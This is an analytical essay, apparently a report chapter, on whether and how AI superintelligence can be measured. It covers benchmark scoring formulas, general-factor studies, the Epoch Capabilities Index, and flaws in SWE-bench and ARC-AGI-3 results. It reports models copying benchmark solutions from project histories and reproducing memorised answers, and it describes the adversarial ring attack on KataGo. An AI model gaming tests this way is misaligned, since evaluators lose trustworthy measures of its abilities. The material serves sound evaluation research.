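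Nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method exists for finding *K*. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will never stop. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. If a change of language makes an environment's shortest program 10 bits shorter, that environment's weight rises 1,024-fold.

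The definition is still useful in theory because it identifies a best possible agent, which Hutter called AIXI. Nobody could build AIXI, since its choices are also uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to argue that intelligence forms a continuum from human level up to AIXI, so the exact threshold for superintelligence matters little. They don't use it to grade real systems, and they accept that a system's abilities on actual tasks may be uneven even if its Legg-Hutter score rises smoothly. They also suggest limiting the sum to tasks of human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would again have to choose the tasks.

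In 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, tried to make a usable test from the same mathematics. Their idea is that a system understands data if it can compress the data into a short rule that also predicts what comes next. They gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

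where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model finds a genuine rule, ρ₂ the share for which it merely lists the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ the share for which it simply repeats the sequence. Each δ measures how well those answers compress the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that only repeats what it sees can score at most 0.01.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042. It reproduced every sequence, but always by listing positions. The newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored 0.000. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic reasoning while they improve on tests designed around humans. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, said of an earlier version of the study that such models "are not moving towards real intelligence", according to King's College London's *New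 study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025).

The scores can't support such a broad conclusion. A modern model could easily avoid a wrong answer on any of these sequences by copying it out. The newer models' failure rate of 100 per cent may therefore mean that they tried to give real rules and got them wrong, or misread what the testers wanted. For a sequence with no pattern, copying is also close to the best possible answer, yet the formula gives it almost no credit. The perfect score of 1.000 is shared by AIXI, which nobody can run, and the researchers' own compression method, which they say achieves it "by design". They also use that method to judge how well the other systems compress.

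When the researchers included sequences of ordinary whole numbers, the language models did much better. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas and based the ranking on binary sequences alone. Their explanation may be right, since famous number sequences are common in training data, but the ranking now depends on one unusual kind of puzzle. The test also has no human baseline, and its designers don't expect people to do well on it, so a system could score low and still be superhuman at this task.

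### How much a system can do, and how evenly

An average score can't distinguish a system that fails only on hard tasks from one that fails unpredictably. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed separate measures to tell them apart, starting from a curve that shows the share of tasks a system gets right at each level of difficulty. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) builds on this curve.

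Suppose two systems attempt a set of tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. System A completes every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. System B completes half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both get 50 per cent right, and the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty, a natural measure of how much each can do, is 5 for both. But a user can rely on A for any task of difficulty 4, whereas B is as likely to fail at a trivial task as at the hardest one.

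If each kind of task has a breaking point, the difficulty at which the system starts to fail, then the standard deviation of these points measures how uneven the system's abilities are. A's breaking points are all at 5, so their standard deviation is 0. Half of B's are at 0 and half are at 10 or above. If those above 10, the end of the scale, are counted as 10, the standard deviation is 5. A system with a smaller standard deviation is more general, in the sense that its success depends more on how hard a task is and less on which task it is.

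The choice of formula can change how general a system appears. Dhar and colleagues measure how widely a system's successes are scattered across difficulties and define generality as one divided by that spread. By their formula, a system that does everything up to difficulty 2 has a generality of 1.22, and one that does everything up to difficulty 4 has 0.43. The stronger system scores as much less general, although neither fails at anything below its limit. Measuring the spread of a system's breaking points avoids this problem because that spread is zero for both.

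A system that does every trivial task and nothing else has perfectly even abilities, so evenness is useful only alongside a measure of how much the system can do. Measuring evenness also requires a single scale of difficulty for very different tasks. Human working time is one candidate, but talking a stranger out of a firm belief in five minutes may be harder than doing a week of routine programming repairs. Without a common scale, testers can compare how even two systems are within security or within persuasion, but not across both.

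### How the combining rule decides the verdict

Suppose testers have solved all these problems and can express a system's performance in each area as a multiple of the best human's. A hypothetical system might score 1.4 in security, 0.7 in research, 0.8 in planning and 1.3 in persuasion. The best human is a different person in each area.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | Better than the best humans |
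| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) | 1.00 | Level with them |
| Minimum | 0.7 | Worse |
| Share of areas above 1 | One half | Better in two areas, worse in two |

The same four results yield every possible verdict. Changing the weights can also reverse the verdict based on the mean. Research and development combines two of Bostrom's six superpowers, which is a reason to count it twice, and doing so lowers the mean from 1.05 to 0.98.

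The ordinary mean also gives contradictory answers depending on which way the testers divide. If they express the humans' performance as a multiple of the system's, the four numbers become 0.71, 1.43, 1.25 and 0.77, with a mean of 1.04. The humans are then on average 4 per cent better than the system, although the original division made the system 5 per cent better than the humans. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because inverting all four numbers inverts the result. It also penalises weakness more heavily, and a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5's ten scores in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues would have a geometric mean of 0 because it scored 0 for memory storage.

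For the four-area claim, a system should be judged by its weakest area, because no lead in security can make up for a deficit in research. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a mathematical proposal for grading AI, also uses the minimum. It scores a system in each family of tasks by its worst result on any set of tests for that family, and the system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family. This guards against developers reporting only the favourable tests. But adding tests can lower a score and never raise it, so a single faulty test can make a good system fail.

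Measurement error causes a similar problem. Suppose a system is 10 per cent better than the best human in all four areas, a true score of 1.1, and test results typically miss the true score by 0.1 in either direction. The system then has a 16 per cent chance of appearing worse than the best human in any one area, and a 50 per cent chance of appearing worse in at least one of the four (1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). Using the minimum fairly therefore requires precise tests in every area, or a statement of how confident the testers are that each true score exceeds 1. Some proposed criteria for superintelligence instead require a set margin on a set share of tasks, so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single worst result.

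Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number, which is more convenient than a profile for tracking progress over time. Such an index loses a great deal of information unless the abilities rise together.

### Is breadth the wrong target?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the whole effort to measure breadth. They include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They argue that humans aren't general at all. Evolution equipped people for a limited range of tasks, and people seem general to themselves because they can't see what lies outside it. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary program can beat him.

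They also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones. The more tasks a system takes on, the less of its limited resources it has for each, and training on one task can make it worse at another. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. AlphaFold made its breakthrough by concentrating on proteins, and they see no reason for the same system to do unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. They would measure how quickly a system learns new skills rather than its breadth. Their goal is a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything humans do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't.

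In December 2025, LeCun argued that human intelligence is not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

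Both sides may be right about their own sense of "general", but the dispute hardly affects the four-area claim, which is about four kinds of work that people already do. The theorem doesn't settle much either, because it concerns performance averaged over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern that anyone could learn. Real tasks share a lot of structure. For example, a system that understands code can use that knowledge both to find a security flaw and to run an experiment. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and they recommend that systems first acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a generalist loses to specialists in these four areas.

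Measuring learning speed does not remove the need to choose tasks either. Testers would have to decide which new skills to teach the system, and a system that quickly learned ten board games might be slow to learn negotiation. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the target to tasks with "utility" but do not specify what counts as useful. In support of testing widely, Dhar and colleagues argue that results from *n* tasks predict performance on new, related tasks more reliably than a result from one, with an error bound smaller by a factor of about √*n*. Sixteen tasks would thus reduce the bound to about a quarter, if testers draw them from the same range as the future tasks.

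If the specialization argument is correct, tests should show that the best system in each of the four areas beats, in its own area, any single system that does all four kinds of work. Every area could then have an AI that outperforms the best experts years before one system does so in all of them. Learning speed would also matter when interpreting a profile like the invented one. A system at 0.7 in research that could reach 1.1 after a week of further training is much closer to meeting the claim than one that would stay at 0.7.

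## Do scores on different tasks reflect one general ability?

Nobody can test a system on every task in security, research, planning and persuasion. If one general ability determined all of the system's scores, a few good tests would be enough to estimate that ability and predict the other scores. A single system would also be more likely to lead in all four areas. But if each ability develops separately, a record score in mathematics is no evidence of how well a system persuades people.

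Psychologists call such a quantity a general factor. Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI researchers now look for one in the scores of language models.

### Finding a factor in a table of scores

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the differences between scores. Suppose four models take four tests, with these invented results:

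| Model | Coding | Maths | Science | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 75 | 60 |

Each step from A to D adds 20 points in coding, 10 in maths and 15 in science. One number per model (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D) is therefore enough to reproduce all twelve scores in the first three columns. The coding score, for example, is 20 plus 20 times that number. This number is the factor, and a test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the factor. Coding, maths and science have loadings of 1. Persuasion has a loading of 0, since A and D, the weakest and strongest models on the other tests, tie for first place.

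Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. If all four tests count equally, the factor accounts for (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 75 per cent of the total. The factor is useless for predicting persuasion, even though 75 per cent sounds like good evidence of a general ability. If the testers had left persuasion out, the figure would have been 100 per cent.

### What researchers have found in real scores

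The early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the skill of predicting text). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension was the largest factor and correlated at about 0.5 with reasoning and 0.4 with language modelling, so the abilities were related but distinct.

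David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a much stronger general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). But a statistical model with only that factor fitted their data poorly, so they added a narrower factor for specialist knowledge and for reading and writing. In their subtitle, they ask whether the general factor indicates intelligence or "achievement", meaning what models have learned. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one dominant factor in tests given in Danish.

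The models in those studies are long obsolete, but the pattern has persisted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor on which every test loaded above 0.76, so no test resembled the persuasion column in the invented table. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an even more dominant factor in a small set of older benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the largest factor |
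|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33% of what the tests share |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some studies used principal component analysis. This is closely related to factor analysis but summarises all the variation in the scores, not only the part that tests share. The percentages also depend on the choice of tests. The 90 per cent comes from two maths tests, two tests of knowledge and one of coding. Outside that core set, the same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though the study was so small that this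 could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broader and more recent set of benchmarks and found that the largest component accounted for about half of the variation.

A strong common factor is therefore well replicated on the benchmarks researchers usually give to language models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has built a widely used index based on this factor.

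### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Chess websites give ratings to puzzles as well as players, so that a player's chance of solving a puzzle depends on the difference between the two ratings. Epoch AI treats AI models as the players and benchmarks as the puzzles. The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

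*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them needs only slightly more capability to answer most of them.

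WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what a word in a sentence refers to, is the simplest example. Ho and colleagues set its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 to anchor the scale. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83 per cent. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93 per cent. Another gain of the same size would raise the score only to 98 per cent. The benchmark would then be close to saturation, where it no longer separates the best systems.

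A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Models can still be compared despite the missing scores, as long as the sets of benchmarks they took overlap. If one group of models took benchmarks 1 and 2 and a newer group took benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 link the two groups.

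For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average. It also predicted a measure that was not in the data, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining tests gives better predictions than relying on one, at least for the software tasks that METR used.

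Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By September 2026, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. At the start of that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 (90 per cent confidence interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it, so the order of the four was uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out a few days later and scored 167. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

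Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether any such scale can show how fast AI is improving. A measure may rank models correctly but overstate some gaps between them and understate others. On that view, the index is better evidence that GPT-6 Astra's capability exceeds GPT-5's than of how large the gap is.

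### A second dimension

A single number misses some consistent differences between companies' models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI found the same kind of difference when it looked for a second component in its data. Models scored high on this component if they were good at operating a computer, simulated office work and the factory-building game Factorio, but relatively poor at understanding video and solving the hardest maths problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's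 known emphasis on coding.

Models with the same index value can score very differently on an individual test. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both had an index value of 138.6 at particular settings, but on a benchmark of competition maths Claude scored 40 per cent and o3-mini scored 64 per cent.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor. On the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It gives more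 weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which they would need less of if skills transferred freely.

If the deep explanation is right, a model that keeps improving at research should also become more persuasive without any training in persuasion. If the contingent one is right, progress in persuasion depends on whether somebody works on it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they could not have practised, to see whether the general factor still predicts their scores. Such tasks are hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

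### Predicting success from what a task demands

Another approach is to rate what each task demands. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe, which rates questions on 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics. Testers then compare the ratings with a system's successes and failures to estimate the highest demand it can meet on each scale. A separate program uses the ratings to predict whether the system will succeed at a new question.

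Zhou and colleagues tried ADeLe on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Its predictions for two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were right about 88 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive if the models usually succeed, because always predicting success for a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly would be right 80 per cent of the time. The more useful result is that ADeLe predicted better than rival methods, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

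ADeLe can also explain failures that a single index can't. Two models with the same index value may fail for different reasons, one because it lacks knowledge of chemistry and the other because it loses track of long instructions. But ADeLe can extend results to a new area only if its scales include what that area demands. Persuasion tasks would be especially hard to rate because their difficulty depends on the listener, and an argument that convinces one voter may not convince another.

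### Why the factor may not extend to all four areas

A common factor can arise simply because a study includes both weak and strong models. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, the taller pupils know more words, since height and vocabulary both grow with age. Language models have similarly improved at many things at once as developers used more data and computing power. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of model size. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a few components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues report that, within some families of models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training.

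Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure was only about 0.1 lower for pairs from different categories than for pairs from the same category. But it warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. METR's time horizons, for instance, include both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025.

The four-area claim is about the best systems, which differ from each other much less than models in general do. Suppose scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across all models, but the best models vary only a third as much on one of the benchmarks. The standard formula for a restricted range then gives a correlation of only about 0.34 among the best models. So the factor may reliably separate this year's models from those of 2023 but still poorly predict which current model is most persuasive.

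Even among similar models, a strong correlation between scores on different tests need not come from one ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about test scores in 1916, in reply to Spearman. If there were 100 small, independent abilities and each test drew equally on a random 50 of them, two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5 without any general ability. A general factor calculated from such correlations would still predict scores on other tests that draw on the same 100 abilities, but not on tests that need different ones.

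Dhar and colleagues conclude that testers should measure how widely a system succeeds without assuming that a hidden trait explains it. They note that the models that score highest on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index leave out much of the four-area claim. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts them into coding, maths, agentic tasks (in which a model takes actions over many steps), knowledge and writing. The September 2026 list includes Cybench and ExploitBench, which test security skills, and several games and puzzles that require planning under fixed rules. None of the 59 appears to test persuasion, and chess puzzles are a poor test of strategy in business or politics, where opponents can change the rules. As with the invented table, a factor that fits every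 benchmark in the data may not fit a missing one. Epoch AI has since added separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general one omits, so it is better evidence about that area.

The index also has no built-in point that marks the ability of a human expert. A value of 150 means that a model is about as capable as GPT-5. Researchers could enter people's scores as if each person were another model, but the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Suppose a visual puzzle benchmark has a difficulty of 3 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a maths benchmark has a difficulty of 1, and both have a slope of 1. A person who scores 95 per cent on the puzzles and 10 per cent on the maths would have a capability of 5.9 based on the puzzles and −1.2 based on the maths, far above GPT-5's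 2.65 on one test and far below it on the other. At most, a high index value can help testers decide which systems to compare with experts.

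## Why does a superhuman result on a narrow task not settle the general claim?

For most of the history of AI, systems with superhuman skill at one task could do little else. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes chess as a stand-in for national technological achievement during the Cold War. But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess, and AlphaGo could only play Go. Image classifiers from AlphaGo's period sometimes named the object in a photograph more accurately than people did, but they couldn't answer a question about the picture.

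A record set by a general-purpose model from 2026 is better evidence of wide ability than Deep Blue's victory was, but it is still far from enough to establish the four-area claim. Suppose a model outscores expert programmers on a benchmark of software repairs. Concluding that it is superhuman in all four areas requires four inferences, each with its own assumption.

| From | To | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
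| The score | Ability at that type of task | The model worked out the answers, and the marking was right |
| Ability at that type of task | Ability in the area | The tasks represent the area |
| Ability in the area | Ability in the world | The skill survives opponents and conditions that the test left out |
| Ability in one area | Ability across areas | The other areas depend on the same skill |

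### Faulty marking and memorised answers

SWE-bench Verified was the usual test of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026. It has 500 problems from open-source projects, which OpenAI picked from a larger set after three engineers reviewed each one for fairness. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before someone fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

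Progress then slowed, and the record rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these problems had serious faults. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a function with the exact name `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for features that the description did not include. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the description covered only one.

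The 59.4 per cent applies only to the hard problems and amounts to 82 of the full 500, or 16 per cent. If the other problems were sound, a flawless programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 per cent, barely above the record.

A model can beat that programmer if its training data included the answers, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description. Gemini sometimes did this when given only the problem's ID. Contamination is hard to avoid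 when the problems come from public code that developers also use for training.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but these errors don't cancel out when a model is compared with people. If a test checks for a requirement that the problem doesn't state, a model can still pass if it saw the answer in training, while a human expert who has never seen the project will fail. The model then looks superhuman on the problems where programming skill made little difference.

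OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best models' pass rate on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken. After AI agents reviewed the problems, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. A team of software engineers counted 249.

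A pass rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 problems, but the lower count of broken problems leaves only 531 sound ones, and the higher count leaves 482. At least 56 passes therefore came from broken problems, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these problems had tests too lenient to catch an incomplete repair. Models may have looked up other answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

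An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the problems unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate was higher, perhaps because it also included problems that were too easy to pass.

### One model, two scores

Even when a benchmark's problems are sound and have not leaked, a score may reflect the harness as much as the model. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players must explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan effective moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

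On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness works with any company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

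Memory seems to have mattered more than thinking time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the gain was 55 points rather than 92.

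It isn't obvious which of Astra's scores is fairer. Human players remember what they tried a minute ago, so a harness that discards much of a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that humans don't face. The adapter's score is probably the better guide to what a user can achieve, while the standard score is better for comparing companies. Either way, a test of the four-area claim would have to use the same harness in every area.

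Astra was also compared with the median tested human, a much lower standard than the best player. It needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, which Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". A score of 99.9 per cent also leaves almost no room to measure a lead over the best players.

### Tests that miss their target

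A test can be free of errors and leaks and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and AI researchers have argued about it for years. Raji and colleagues criticised ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, both of which people treated as measures of general ability. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, had described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects".

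The title of Raji and colleagues' paper refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues thought that benchmarks of "general" ability were as arbitrary as the museum's rooms. The benchmarks' creators had mostly used whatever tasks were easy to collect, without a theory of vision or language to guide the choice.

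Both benchmarks are now too easy for the best models, but the problem remains. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 32.4 per cent included a comparison with humans. Most therefore could not have supported a claim of superhuman ability, even with a perfect score.

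One of the review's examples is the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and when two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Its percentages are therefore a rough guide to academic practice and don't measure the tests that companies use today.

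*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) tested this more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models similarly, and agree with each other more than with a benchmark of something else. This often did not hold for capability benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another.

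Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), answer format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as the ability they were meant to measure. Tests that used another language model as the judge tended to give similar results, whatever they were supposed to measure. This matters particularly for persuasion, because a high score from an AI judge may only show what that judge prefers.

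A test's label can be misleading. One question in BBQ, a popular test of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by improving the model's reasoning without changing its bias.

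### A superhuman player that amateurs can beat

The rules of Go define the task completely, the winner is never in doubt, and the best programs are far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. KataGo was using 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Even with ten million steps, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

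Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

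An expert Go player on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to win over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

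One of KataGo's developers explained the weakness in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it trains on too few of them, and what it learns about ordinary groups of stones doesn't carry over. Games against professionals were unlikely to expose the gap, since strong players also have little reason to build rings.

Several fixes have helped but have not solved the problem. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of that fix in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns improving. The table gives the win rates of attackers that used the ring trick.

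| KataGo's defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rates don't fall steadily, because the attackers also improved. Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against new ones. One new attacker exploited a rule against repeating positions instead of using rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones, and won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at a lower search setting.

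Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to see whether the older type was at fault. The ring trick beat that program too. KataGo has since moved to transformers, and in September 2026 its training site described their training as fast and healthy. The new networks are probably much stronger than Tseng's program, which was just short of superhuman. Nobody seems to have published a test of the old attacks on them, so it is unclear whether they have the same weakness.

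KataGo is superhuman against ordinary opponents, but amateurs who know its weakness can beat it. Computer security, planning and persuasion all involve opponents who look for such weaknesses. Much research does not, because a chemical reaction, for example, doesn't adapt to the chemist's strategy.

The example has two limits. The first is that the attacker practised at length against a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas a company defending its network may get only one chance to learn how an AI intruder behaves. But people have also used the ring trick to beat other leading Go programs that they couldn't practise on in this way. The second is that humans have blind spots too, which fraudsters exploit. But a human who loses to a trick can watch for it in the next game, while KataGo will remain vulnerable to it until its developers retrain it.

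### Which tasks testers choose

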